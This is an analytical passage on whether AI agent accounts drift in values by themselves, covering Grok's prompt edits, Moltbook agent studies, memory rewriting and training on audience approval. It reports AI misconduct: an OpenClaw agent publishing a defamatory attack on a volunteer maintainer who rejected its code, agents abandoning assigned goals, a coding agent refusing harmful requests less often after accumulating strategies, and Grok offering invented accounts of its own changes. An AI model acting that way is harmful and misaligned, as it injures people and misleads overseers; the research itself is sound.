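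On 9 July, Musk gave a different explanation, saying that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" (quoted by PolitiFact). Both explanations can be true, since a prompt that invites offensive answers has more effect on a model that also complies with users who ask for them. Full Fact's *How to stop AI chatbots going rogue* (2025) blames human instructions for Grok's tone, but argues that changing the prompts but not the training data would change its style and nothing fundamental. The Times test is evidence against this argument if reversing an answer about political violence is more than a change of style.

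Without the prompts and xAI's statements, a reader would have had good reason to suspect autonomous drift. Grok gave opposite answers to the same questions weeks apart, on several subjects at once, which is better evidence of a change in values than anything in Truth Terminal's posts. Grok also regularly replies to people on X, so it might plausibly have absorbed their opinions. The weakest part of the case for drift would have been how briefly each version lasted. Grok said on 8 July that there were "potentially infinite" genders and by 11 July that there were two, and xAI changed the prompt again four days later.

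Grok's own explanation of a change in its answers does not establish the cause. According to Scientific American's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Has Started Reciting Climate Denial Talking Points*, the climate scientist Andrew Dessler remarked that Grok's answers on climate change differed from those of earlier versions. When a reporter then asked Grok about the change, it replied that xAI had taken steps to make it politically neutral. This was plausible, but a language model has no record of its earlier prompts unless someone puts one in its context, so Grok may have been repeating what the press had written about it.

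### Agents with known settings

Grok's case shows that an edited prompt can reverse an account's opinions, but it doesn't show how a prompt's effect compares with that of the model or other settings. Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, ran 13 OpenClaw agents on Moltbook for a week to make that comparison. A timer started each agent about every 20 minutes, which gave roughly 400 sessions per agent.

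One agent, the control, had OpenClaw's default files and ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Four agents had different SOUL.md files. Contrarian was told to challenge any consensus, Explainer to explain every idea in detail, Mirror to reflect the tone of others, and Oracle to speak rarely and cryptically. Four others kept the default files but ran on Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT 5.4 or Qwen 3.6 Plus. The last four had extra rules in AGENTS.md. Two were given free rein and two were told to be strictly cautious, and one agent in each pair had memory between sessions.

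| Setting varied | Words per post or comment | Contradicting phrases per 100 sentences | Submolts used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona file (4 agents) | 9 to 261 | 3 to 33 | 4 to 9 |
| Model (4 agents) | 96 to 216 | 14 to 20 | 1 to 6 |
| Rules and memory (4 agents) | 66 to 93 | 5 to 7 | 4 to 11 |
| Nothing (control) | 92 | 11 | 8 |

The persona file had by far the largest effect on how much the agents wrote and how often they disagreed. An operator who replaced Explainer's file with Oracle's would probably cut the account's average post to a small fraction of its length. Changing the model had a smaller effect, but it would still be easy to notice. With the same persona file, the agent on Opus wrote more than twice as much per post as the one on GPT 5.4.

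The persona file had the largest effect partly because of how the researchers wrote the files. In Oracle's file, they wrote that one precise sentence beats a paragraph and forbade questions, so its nine-word posts without questions show mainly that the model followed instructions. Milder edits would presumably have smaller effects. The researchers measured length, phrasing and choice of submolt, which can't show whether any setting changed what an agent favoured.

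A more serious problem is that only one agent ran in each condition. Nobody knows how much two agents with identical settings would have differed after a week on Moltbook, so it is hard to tell small effects from chance. For example, Wilson and colleagues suggest that the agent Drifter wrote shorter posts, averaging 66 words, because it lacked memory. But Ghost also had no memory and was instructed to prefer short responses, yet its posts averaged 93 words, the most of the four agents with special rules.

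The control and the four agents on other models also received different messages at the start of each session. The control was instructed to act according to its SOUL.md personality, while the other four were only asked to engage with the platform. All four contradicted others more often than the control and asked fewer questions. The different message may have contributed to this, so the comparison with the control doesn't isolate the effect of the model. Comparisons among the four are more reliable because they received the same message.

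The study compared agents whose files stayed fixed all week, and the agents had no permission to rewrite SOUL.md. The results therefore give a rough idea of how far apart two versions of an account might be, but not of how quickly an account would move from one to the other. Wilson and colleagues name edits during a run as a subject for future work.

### The platform as editor

Many agents on Moltbook called their owners "my human", a phrase that apparently came from the site's own instructions. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, a study of the site's first two weeks, Li (2026) traced it to the instruction file, SKILL.md, which suggested that agents share something they had helped "your human" with that day. Readers could easily take the phrase as a sign of affection or of a shared identity.

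The phrase appeared in 17.2% of posts before the site shut down over its security breach and in 4.4% after it restarted on 3 February. Only 0.3% of posts over the two weeks matched Li's search for stories about helping one's human, so most agents that used the phrase were not carrying out the suggestion. They seem to have picked up the site's word for an owner and used it in posts about other subjects.

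Li attributes the drop to a temporary disruption of the suggestions. This is possible, but the figures don't establish it. Posts about consciousness became 2.5 times rarer across the same restart, and hostile posts about humanity seven times rarer, so the decline was not specific to wording from the file. The mix of posts also changed. Casual social posts, where an agent would be most likely to mention its human, fell by about 60% just after the restart. Comparing the same agents before and after would show whether they dropped the phrase or whether the agents that used it left.

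In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) compiled a longer record of Moltbook's three instruction files, using 41 archived copies from 30 January to 5 March. They found six changes and compared activity on the site before and after each one, usually for a week on either side. None of the six changes removed the suggestions at the restart, which is another reason to doubt Li's explanation.

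On 5 February, the interval between agents' visits was cut to 30 minutes, and the share of posts that received any comment then fell from 90% to 32%. Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute the fall to a surge in new posts, which grew faster than the number of comments. If they are right, agents may have been as willing to reply as before, even though they might have seemed to lose interest in each other.

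The paper's main conclusion is that hard limits changed behaviour at once, whereas agents ignored soft advice, such as encouragement to upvote good posts, until the site made it a step in their routine. Its figures only partly support this. A limit on comments introduced on 31 January had no visible effect. After a ban on cryptocurrency promotion in the largest submolt, "general", daily posts about cryptocurrency fell by 83%, but their share of posts there fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%. Other posts there must therefore have fallen by about 79%, so most of the decline had little to do with the ban.

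The cap on new agents, introduced on 8 February, raises a similar problem. Average actions on an agent's first day fell from 32.9 to 4.0, while posts barely changed, from 3.8 to 3.6. Other actions, mainly comments, must have fallen from about 29 to less than one. The cap allowed 20 comments, so it can't explain the whole fall by itself. Comments also fell across the whole site, from a peak of 2.2 million in one day between 4 and 6 February to fewer than 10,000 a day on 11 and 12 February.

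The clearest evidence that instructions affect agents comes from about 1 March, when the site rewrote the routine and told agents not to post just because some time had passed. Daily posts fell by 48%, as one would expect if agents obeyed. The site did not enforce this instruction, so an instruction's effect may depend on whether it appears in the routine or elsewhere. The evidence is uncertain because posting had surged in the previous week and the comparison covers only four days after the change. The new routine also told agents to upvote whatever they enjoyed, but the share of comments with upvotes rose only from 4.4% to 4.8%.

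Some habits persisted through all six changes, such as a flattering tone and nearly identical self-descriptions, and Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute these to the models. The persona files could also be a source, since new OpenClaw agents start with the same SOUL.md template. Either way, distinguishing habits that changed from those that persisted is useful when looking for drift. If agents with different operators begin to post twice as often in the same week, the platform's instructions are a likely cause. If only the agents that run on one provider's model lose their flattering tone, a model update is more likely.

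### Why slow change does not rule out edits

Most of the changes described so far would be sudden, but an operator can also change an account gradually through many small edits, so a change over months doesn't show that the account changed by itself. Suppose an account devotes 10% of its posts to a theme, and 20 edits over six months each add two percentage points, bringing the share to 50%. If the account publishes 50 posts a week, chance alone can move the weekly share by about 13 points in either direction when the true share is 30%. Readers could not pick out steps of two points, and the change would look smooth.

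An operator who adjusts the prompt whenever a post annoys them will tend to push the account in the same direction each time, even without a plan. Musk's public complaints about Grok followed roughly this pattern. According to heise's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"*, the Times found that Grok's answers had become increasingly conservative since May, with one exception just after the antisemitic posts. Someone who sampled Grok's answers once a month could have mistaken a series of edits for a steady drift.

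A single edit can also look gradual. OpenClaw agents can keep one long session running across many visits, so text written under the old instructions stays in the context for a while and may make new posts resemble the old ones. In a large group of accounts, operators may install the same new persona template at different times, so the group's average changes slowly over weeks even though each account changes suddenly.

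Slow change in an account is evidence against a single edit that took full effect at once. To rule out a series of edits, researchers would need a complete, dated history of the account's instructions and models. xAI's published prompts were meant to provide part of such a history for Grok, but they lacked the line that the company blamed for Grok's worst posts.

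## Memory and persona files that the agent rewrites itself

With the model's weights frozen, autonomous drift can build up only in the files an agent rewrites or in the record of a long session. Whether it builds up there depends on what the agent writes down, how it shortens those notes, and how closely it follows them later.

### The memory loop

For an agent that posts on Moltbook, the loop runs as follows:

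1. The agent wakes, reads its files and the current feed, and posts.
2. It writes a note about the session in that day's file.
3. Later, it goes through the daily notes and copies what seems important into MEMORY.md, usually in a shorter form. It may also edit SOUL.md.
4. The next session starts with the new versions of these files, and the agent posts again.

Bau Lab reports that a new agent is generic, but after a week it has opinions about AI identity and a running feud with another agent over which of them coordinates better. The lab's website, which seems to be partly the agents' work, describes this as growing into the environment. The change is consistent with an agent being shaped by files it rewrites itself, but it could also come from a week of conversation with people.

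To strengthen a trait, the agent has to record it more readily than other things and then act on the record. Suppose that 10% of the posts by Pincer, the invented systems administrator, are combative. A combative post is 1.5 times as likely as any other to end up in its notes, because a quarrel seems worth recording. If *p* is the share of combative posts, their share of the notes is

*s* = 1.5*p* / (1 + 0.5*p*),

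which is 14% at first. Let *w* be the weight of the notes in what Pincer writes next, and suppose that the rest of the context alone would keep the share at 10%. The share of combative posts in the next round is then

(1 − *w*) × 10% + *w* × *s*.

If *w* is 1, Pincer reproduces the mix in its notes, and the combative share passes 50% after six rounds and continues towards 100%. If *w* is 0.8, the share levels off at 50%, and if *w* is 0.5, at about 16%, a change that most readers would miss. The same bias in note-taking can therefore change an account a lot or very little, depending on *w*. An agent that preferred to record its calmer posts would become less combative.

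### One memory line over five sessions

Counting posts doesn't measure how a note's wording changes. In this invented example, Pincer's operator still sells a backup tool, and Pincer still answers questions about the tool's faults.

| Session | Line in Pincer's files | Effect of the rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| 1, daily note | A user who had insulted me asked about the restore bug. Might be trolling. Didn't answer, will post the workaround tomorrow. | |
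| 2, daily note | Insulting user asked about the restore bug, probably trolling. Didn't answer. | The plan to reply is gone, and "might" has become "probably" |
| 3, MEMORY.md | Trolls ask about the restore bug. Don't answer them. | One user has become a group, and an event has become a rule |
| 4, MEMORY.md | Questions about bugs are usually bait. Don't engage. | One bug has become all bugs |
| 5, SOUL.md | I don't take the bait. I stand by our product. | A rule has become a self-description |

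Each version is a tolerable summary of the one before, but the last would lead Pincer to do the opposite of what it planned in the first. In the sixth session, a polite user asks why a backup failed, and Pincer brushes the question off. It then notes that it ignored another piece of bait, which seems to confirm the rule. Since Pincer no longer answers such questions, it has little chance to find out that most of them are sincere. If this continues for months, with every user and every product, Pincer's values have drifted by the definition used here, although nobody else edited its files or planted an instruction.

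### What rewriting does to notes

Several experiments have found the kinds of error that the example relies on. In *Memory Is a Derivation*, Liu and Zhao (2026) checked 400 unedited notes that two memory systems had written about long conversations. They searched the earlier conversation for support, including passages that the system had not cited, and found that between 17% and 21% of the notes lacked it. Typical errors include a cause that nobody mentioned and a plan recorded as something that had happened. Having a second model check the notes helped little, because the models they tried accepted between 59% and 89% of the unsupported ones. The exact rates are uncertain because other models also made most of the judgements about what counted as support.

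Rewriting can also make claims more certain. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, asked five models to paraphrase or simplify sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. Most of the models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to make a claim more certain as to make it less certain. When a version of Claude 4.5 paraphrased medical sentences repeatedly, 20% were more certain after one pass and 40% after five. With scientific sentences, however, most of the change came in the first pass. A note that an agent rewrites every week may become more certain with each rewrite, or most of the change may come in the first rewrite.

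Losing detail is often useful. *Use and Disuse* (2026) tracks individual memories of an agent that did household tasks in ALFWorld, a text simulation. One note began by describing a single operation with a desk lamp. The agent then confirmed that the operation worked with several kinds of object, and later versions of the note left out the list of objects. The agent had learned something general and no longer needed the individual episodes. It also reinterpreted its failures. After it found apples and potatoes in later tasks, its notes attributed the earlier failed searches to the effort of searching. This could be a sensible correction or a convenient excuse, and someone who had only the latest note could not tell which.

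Repeatedly rewriting an agent's memory can do more harm than good. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), agents in several simulated environments rewrote their memories after each batch of tasks. Their performance improved or held steady for a while and then declined, in some cases below that of the same agents without memory. The rewrites dropped useful details and added false rules. GPT-5.4 began to fail some of a set of 19 puzzles, all of which it had solved without memory, even though it was given the correct solutions at every rewrite.

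*What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026), a theoretical paper on how agents compress their memories, offers an explanation. If an agent discards the original each time it writes a summary, an error in one summary affects what it looks up for the next, and errors should grow faster than the number of rewrites. If it keeps the originals and consults them, errors should stay roughly constant. OpenClaw agents keep their daily notes on disk, so Pincer could find its plan to post the workaround, but nothing in "I stand by our product" indicates that there is anything to look for.

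### Whether notes change what an agent does

A distorted note matters only if the agent acts on it. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* with MEMDRIFT, a set of 105 invented work tasks in fields such as healthcare, finance and law. In each task, a model had to run a tool and choose its settings. The researchers gave the model no memories, neutral memories about the user's private life, or memories that showed a personal trait of the user, such as impatience or thrift. None of the memories were relevant to the task. In one scenario, the user likes to skim novels, and the model has to decide how thoroughly to check a product catalogue before a large merge.

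The degradation rate for each scenario is the share of critical settings that changed from the value chosen without memories to a worse one. The average rates for the eight models ranged from 0.05 to 0.12 with neutral memories and from 0.38 to 0.83 with biased ones. Since the task, the tool and the model stayed the same, the content of the memories must have caused the difference.

These rates describe a worst case. A program made up to four attempts at each scenario to find the version that changed GPT-5.2's choices the most, and the memories often shared words with the tool's settings. When Dabas and colleagues gave each task biased memories from a different scenario, without shared words, the effect fell to 85% of its original size for Gemini 3.1 Pro and to 41% for GPT-5.4. Ordinary notes would presumably have a smaller effect. But a small proportion of biased memories was enough for nearly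 the full effect, so an agent's choices could shift even if only a small proportion of its notes shared a theme.

The test's memories described a user, whereas an agent that drifts by itself acts on notes about its own experience. The test's results with three widely used memory programs come closer to the loop, because the programs themselves selected what to store from a conversation. They often dropped the private setting and kept a general instruction, so a remark about skimming novels could become a preference for speed in everything. Pincer's note changed in the same way between the second and fourth sessions.

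In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), the memory came from the agent's own work. A coding agent running on a large Qwen model accumulated strategies from earlier tasks, and the researchers then asked it to write harmful programs. With the strategies in its context, its refusal rate fell by 45%, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Of these results, this is the closest to autonomous drift, because the agent answered the same kind of request differently after working through earlier tasks. But the agent wrote code in a test environment, and the experiment doesn't show that an agent's opinions or loyalties would shift in the same way.

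If a memory causes a change, removing the memory should reverse it. In *MemEvoBench* (2026), models gave far fewer unsafe answers when the researchers removed a set of misleading memories. The researchers had created those memories to resemble what an agent might accumulate, so the test shows what such memories do, but not how often agents produce them.

Restoring only the persona file may not be enough. In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) gave GPT-4.1 mini a self-description that called for careful answers, then replaced it with one that called for quick, decisive ones. Another model rated how decisive the answers to five tasks were.

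| Self-description | Memory | Rating for decisiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | None | 2.0 |
| Decisive | None | 7.0 |
| Decisive | Kept from training sessions | 7.0 |
| Careful again | Kept from training sessions | 5.4 |

After Tallam restored the careful description, 68% of the shift remained ((5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0)). An operator who checked only SOUL.md would have found the original text but missed that the agent no longer followed it. However, users had also shaped the agent's memory by repeatedly rewarding speed and confidence during the training sessions, and an agent that had kept the careful description throughout might have picked up the same preference.

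Tallam's follow-up with two other models doesn't settle this. The memory in that experiment was a fixed list of 50 technical questions and answers, with nothing from the period under the decisive description. The models' answers still differed from the originals after Tallam restored the careful description, but Tallam acknowledges that the follow-up can't distinguish a lasting effect of the decisive description from a general response to extra text in the context.

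### Goals in long sessions

An agent can also drift within one long session, where its earlier actions remain in the context. In 2025, Arike and colleagues had several models manage a fictional hedge fund, and some gradually abandoned the goal in their instructions. The researchers attributed this mainly to models continuing the pattern in the transcript. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), Menon, Saebo and colleagues repeated the test with newer models. The instructions told the agent to maximize profit, while messages in the simulation urged it to cut emissions. The drift score was 0 if all the money was in shares serving the assigned goal and 1 if all of it was in shares serving the other goal.

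Over 30 steps, every newer model stayed close to 0, and only the older GPT-4o mini drifted. The researchers then had the newer models take over a session in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Some of them, including Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without its reasoning mode, drifted further. Of the models tested, only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted drift across the trading experiments. A model that resists pressure can still follow a bad example in its own context. For an agent account, that example could be a run of its own odd posts, or posts from an earlier model the operator has since replaced.

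Some of this apparent drift may be inertia rather than a changed goal. In one version, several models put new money into the right shares but didn't sell the wrong ones they already held. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the instructions covered the whole budget. A record can also keep an agent from changing its goal. When the researchers replaced the profit goal with an environmental one after 15 steps, Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning kept pursuing profit. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may behave differently.

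Shortening the record doesn't seem to bring the original behaviour back. *ContextEcho* (2026) covers long programming sessions and 23 models from ten organisations. Some models moved away from their usual assistant manner, mainly in tone and in how they described themselves. Software for long sessions often replaces the transcript with a summary when the transcript gets too long. Across 169 such replacements in 57 sessions, the average score changed by −0.03, within the margin the researchers had set in advance for no meaningful change. But the models were reading another system's transcript, and nobody has tested all 23 on sessions of their own. The result is therefore better evidence of how models respond to a long record than of how they would change while producing one.

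The most dramatic figures on the subject come from simulations and projections rather than measurements. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) used 847 simulated workflows and projections to report that drift became detectable after a median of 73 interactions and that drifting systems completed 42% fewer tasks. Because these figures follow from Rath's assumptions about how agents behave, they can't confirm that real agents drift or show how fast. Lam and colleagues nevertheless cite the paper in their account of how agents reinforce bad routines.

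### From the laboratory to a public account

The measured results make drift in a public account plausible. An agent on Moltbook regularly writes, shortens and rereads its notes with little supervision, and its conduct may sometimes change as a result.

A memory file can explain value drift in a given account only if the agent saved a note that favoured some kind of conduct, later sessions loaded it, and it changed the agent's choices in comparable situations for a long time. In most of the experiments, researchers guaranteed the first two steps by writing the notes and placing them in the context. They also kept the model and the instructions fixed, whereas the operator of a public account can change either on the same day that the agent rewrites its memory. We can learn from a laboratory result how strongly a note might affect an agent, but not whether a particular agent had such a note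 or whether something else changed at the same time.

Some agents leave their persona files mostly unchanged, even when invited to evolve them. In Hugging Face's *I Let a Lobster Run My Jetson*, a user opened an OpenClaw agent's SOUL.md and found mostly the stock text, with a short section on what the agent had learned. When asked why it had not changed more, the agent said it didn't yet have enough experience to rewrite "the foundational stuff", though that may not be the real reason.

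### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun publicly attacked Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer programmer who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. People soon asked whether the agent had rewritten its own persona file into something hostile. As Willison (2026) recounts, the agent's account proposed a small performance improvement to the library, and Shambaugh closed the proposal. The agent replied with a link to a blog post of about 1,100 words that accused him of prejudice. The agent later published an apology.

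Shambaugh first tried to find out whether the agent had been running by itself. According to *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, his series of posts about the incident on The Shamblog, the account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, from a Tuesday evening to the following Friday morning. It published the attack eight hours in. One person could not have kept typing for that long, so a program almost certainly produced most of the activity. But the operator could have sent it a message at any point without changing how the activity record looked.

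The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a "social experiment", according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. In a statement reproduced on The Shamblog, the operator describes asking the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software, manage its own reminders and blog often. Most of the operator's messages were only a few words long. When the agent mentioned a comment on its work, the operator usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denies ordering the attack or reading it before the agent published it, and says they responded to the criticism only by telling the agent to act more professionally.

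Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an agent. These estimates rest partly on a statement that nobody can verify, but his main reasons seem sound. The agent already had a blog and could publish on it, it produced long texts faster than a person could have researched them, and the operator had little reason to expect the post to become famous.

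Even if the agent acted alone, its values may not have drifted. If its operator had written a combative persona file on the first day, it could have published the same attack after its first rejection. One attack is also too little to establish a lasting change. According to Shambaugh, the agent made no other attacks. It also apologised, but by then its operator had told it to behave more professionally. To show drift, one would have to compare its reactions to similar rejections before and after its files changed, and account for the operator switching between models from several companies.

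### Who wrote Rathbun's SOUL.md

The operator also published the agent's persona file. It opens by calling the agent important and "a scientific programming God". It tells the agent to have strong opinions, call things out, support free speech and not stand down when it is right, even if people or other AIs try to intimidate it. It forbids the agent to be an asshole or leak private information, and allows everything else. It doesn't tell the agent to attack people who reject its code. Shambaugh was struck by how tame the file was, since getting a model to behave badly usually takes elaborate tricks.

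Shambaugh considers two possible histories for the file. In the first, the operator wrote it more or less as published. Some lines contain mistakes that a language model would seldom make, such as "Your a scientific programming God!" and the misspelt "ammendment" in the line about free speech. In the second, the agent rewrote the file over time, as the template invites it to. Many lines read like a model's work, the operator claims to have given little guidance, and the agent had spent some time on Moltbook early on. Shambaugh thinks the truth is somewhere in between, and that the operator wrote a few lines and the agent made some edits and additions.

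The operator could not say when the lines about free speech and not standing down, which seem among the most relevant to the attack, were added or changed. If the agent had quarrelled on Moltbook and then added the rule about not standing down, the rule would be a good candidate for autonomous drift. If the operator had typed it on the first day and forgotten about it, drift would not be needed to explain it, but the final text would be the same.

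The style of a line is poor evidence of who wrote it. The misspelling in the free-speech line suggests that a person wrote it, but the agent may have copied a phrase its operator typed in a chat. The polished lines read like a model's writing, but a person may have asked for them. For instance, the rule about strong opinions could have come from the ready-made prompt in OpenClaw's guide to persona files, in which case the change was not autonomous.

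The agent's testimony doesn't help either. In a farewell post about its configuration, it wrote of the file: "I wrote this. Or maybe it was written for me." Like Grok, it could not know how its instructions had changed unless something in its context recorded the change. The version in that post also lacked the last several lines of the operator's version, so either at least one copy was incomplete or someone had changed the file in between. The operator, who was anonymous, came forward only after the attack, so the published text may differ from what the agent read that night, or may even be invented.

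Before the operator appeared, Shambaugh asked whoever ran the agent for the history of SOUL.md, which could have ruled out some of these possibilities. Dated versions would show whether the rule about not standing down was there before the attack and whether it was added alone or with other changes. The history would also need to record whether the operator or the agent made each edit, and what was in the agent's context when it made its own edits. Otherwise, a rule that the agent added five minutes after its operator told it to stop asking for permission would look like the agent's own idea.

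## Replies, votes and money as feedback

Other accounts supply much of what an agent on a social network saves in its notes. They reply to its posts and vote on them, and people sometimes put money into whatever it has made popular. This feedback can change what the agent's account publishes next, whether or not the agent itself changes.

### Four routes from the audience to the posts

Suppose that in March readers start to applaud posts in which Pincer mocks people who lose their files, and that by September Pincer mocks them far more often. The applause could have caused this change in four ways.

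| Route | Do the model's dispositions change? | Would the change outlast the audience? | Who causes it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies enter the context | No | No | The audience |
| The agent saves replies to memory | No, though the agent's conduct may | Yes, while the notes stay in use | The audience and the agent |
| The operator favours what was popular | No | Yes, while the operator keeps the habit | The operator, prompted by the audience |
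| Someone retrains the model on what was popular | Yes | Yes, while that version stays in use | Whoever trains it |

A model's dispositions here are its probabilities of writing each text in a given context, which only retraining changes.

Replies in an agent's context affect its behavior quickly. If Pincer reads ten comments cheering on its mockery, more mockery becomes likely. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a study of Moltbook's first month, found a similar pattern, with 13.7% of comments hostile under hostile posts, compared with 3.6% under other posts. Some subjects provoke quarrels however the first post is worded, so the opening post may not explain the whole difference. Comments also set off activity by agents they don't address, according to *MoltGraph* (2026), which tracks interactions on the site over 30 days. None of this requires an agent to remember anything, so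 once the quarrel leaves its context, the agent should behave as it did before.

Votes can only have this effect if the agent sees them, and it often does. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT!* (2026), a paper on how OpenClaw agents' memories become polluted, points out that Moltbook shows agents signs of prominence and endorsement along with the posts. But seeing a vote count doesn't give an agent a reason to want more votes. In the simulated network of *Learning to Make Friends* (2025), the researchers had to define the agents' rewards for social contact, finding information and self-presentation. They report that without explicit rewards, agents tended to behave purely greedily and showed little of the variety of real users.

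Memory makes the audience's influence last. If Pincer saves a note that readers like posts that mock careless users, the note can keep affecting what it writes after those readers have left. Of the four routes, only memory can lead to autonomous drift, and only if nobody planted the note.

Operators see the votes too, and money gives them a stronger reason to respond than it gives the agent. When Ayrey asked Truth Terminal about $GOAT, a crowd was already celebrating the coin. On 9 February 2026, Moltbook accounts published 356,389 posts containing commands for mbc-20, a scheme for creating and trading tokens. By Feng and colleagues' count, these made up 96% of that day's posts. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) describes the rise of token schemes on the site as spontaneous. Some agents may well have copied the commands from their feeds, but an operator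 who wanted tokens could also have told an agent to make them, or sent the commands with a short script and no language model. The posts would have looked the same in each case.

Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016, is the usual historical example of users corrupting a chatbot. Within a day it was posting racist and pro-Nazi messages, and Microsoft withdrew it. Many of the most notorious messages are not evidence that Tay had learned anything, because users told it to repeat after them and it copied what they typed. But Tay also composed some offensive replies itself, and Microsoft had designed it to learn from conversations, so users may also have changed its behavior. There is no public count of how many posts were copied and how many Tay composed.

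### Training a model on approval

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens when someone retrains a model on what an audience likes. They used two small models that anyone can download, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In the social-media part of the experiment, the procedure was as follows:

1. The model wrote two posts about each of 1,024 news articles.
2. Twenty simulated readers commented on both posts and chose one. GPT-4o mini played all of the readers, each with a different biography.
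3. El and Zou trained the model on the posts that most readers preferred. In a second version, they also trained it to predict the readers' comments.
4. The trained model then competed with the original on 1,024 new articles.

In the basic version, an operator chooses between two drafts and then retrains the model on the choices. Without retraining, the choices would affect only which posts appear. After retraining, the model drafts more of what the readers liked, even if those readers never return.

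| Model and training | Contests won against the original | Posts with disinformation, before and after | Posts encouraging unsafe behaviour, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, preferred posts | 55.4% | 1.7%, 4.0% | 1.6%, 1.7% |
| Qwen, posts and comments | 57.5% | 1.7%, 4.8% | 1.6%, 1.9% |
| Llama, preferred posts | 52.8% | 7.8%, 6.6% | 1.0%, 1.2% |
| Llama, posts and comments | 52.4% | 7.8%, 5.5% | 1.0%, 1.4% |

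The paper's most striking figure is a 188.6% rise in disinformation from Qwen after training on posts and comments. The number of posts with disinformation rose from about 17 in 1,024 to about 49. One of these posts put the death toll of a bombing in Quetta at 80, while the article had reported at least 78. The same training made disinformation less common in Llama's posts.

El and Zou repeated the procedure with sales pitches and election messages. Across the three settings, harmful content increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm, although the researchers had told the models to stay truthful. Most increases were modest. For instance, populist rhetoric in Qwen's election messages rose from about 27% to 30%. The abstract pairs a 4.9% gain in votes with 22.3% more election disinformation, which makes the trade-off look neater than it was, because the two figures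 come from different models. The 4.9% gain came from Llama trained on messages and comments, and the disinformation came from Qwen trained only on preferred messages, which gained 2.4 points in votes.

The simulated readers saw only the posts, not the articles, so they could not easily punish an invented detail. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might, since they can check other sources. The only test with real people used Llama's sales pitches, and participants preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons. GPT-4o made the judgements about harm. People who checked 100 of these judgements mostly agreed with them, but GPT-4o had missed several posts that encouraged unsafe behaviour.

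Nobody appears to have published an independent replication, but El and Zou ran the experiment a second time, describing the simulated readers by age, sex, education, income and place of residence instead of by biography. Training again made the models more appealing and again increased populism and misleading sales claims. But the average change in election disinformation was zero, and posts encouraging unsafe behaviour became slightly rarer. Social-media disinformation rose in only one of the four combinations of model and training. The experiment is therefore good evidence that training on approval can change a model's dispositions for the worse, but weak evidence that it will make a social-media account less truthful.

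OpenClaw doesn't retrain models by default, but an operator could fine-tune a new model every few months on an account's greatest successes. To followers, the persona would seem to be growing into its role, though the drift would not be autonomous.

### Whether votes change agents on Moltbook

Two studies of Moltbook seem to disagree about how agents respond to votes. Feng and colleagues report that agents respond strongly to social rewards. Li and colleagues report "individual inertia", meaning that agents carry on much as before whatever the response. (*The Moltbook Illusion*, the source of the figures on "my human", is by a different Li.)

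| | Li and colleagues | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Launch to 8 February | 27 January to 28 February |
| Posts collected | 290,251 | 1,044,201 |
| Agents compared | Those with enough posts for successive groups of about ten | 45,275 for amount of posting, 9,214 for content |
| What they measured | Whether later posts moved towards popular ones | How much agents posted after their most popular post, and how closely posts matched their profiles |
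| Comparison | The same posts with shuffled votes | None |

Both teams used a program that turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Li and colleagues divided each agent's posts into successive groups of, for example, ten. In each group they found the average embedding of the top 30% by votes and that of the bottom 30%. They then calculated

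net progress = (change in distance from the unpopular posts) − (change in distance from the popular posts),

where each change runs from the current group to the next. If Pincer's mocking posts did well and its next ten posts contained more mockery, the result would be positive. Across the site, the results clustered around zero. When the researchers shuffled the votes within each group, so that they no longer had anything to do with the content, the results looked almost the same. A version based on wording instead of meaning gave the same answer.

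Li and colleagues also compared an agent's posts before and after it commented on someone else's post. Its later posts moved no closer to that post than to a random post from the same day. This is compatible with hostility spreading within threads, because an agent can be drawn into a quarrel and then return to its usual subjects.

The shuffled votes are a good control, but the votes may have contained too little information for the test to find anything. *Let There Be Claws* (2026), which covers almost the same period, reports a Gini coefficient of 0.992 for upvotes. This measure of inequality runs from 0, when every account has the same amount, to nearly 1, when one account has everything. Most agents must therefore have received hardly any upvotes. If nine of an agent's ten posts have the same score, the choice of which three count as popular is largely arbitrary, and the test result would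 be close to zero even for an agent eager to please its readers. An average near zero could also hide a small number of agents that did adapt.

The test also can't detect some kinds of change. Pincer could keep writing about backups but become less honest about them while its embeddings barely changed. Li and colleagues suggest that an agent's direction depends on its model or its initial prompt. That is plausible, but they didn't vary either one.

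Feng and colleagues' result on posting is weaker than it looks. For each agent, they calculated the share of its posts that came after its most upvoted one. They treat a share above 50% as a sign that the agent became more active after that success. Among agents with more than a handful of upvotes in total, the share fell from about 60% for the most popular to about 35% for the least popular.

Much of this pattern could arise without any response to votes. If an agent has *n* posts and the most popular one is equally likely to be any of them, the average share that comes afterwards is

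(*n* − 1) / 2*n*.

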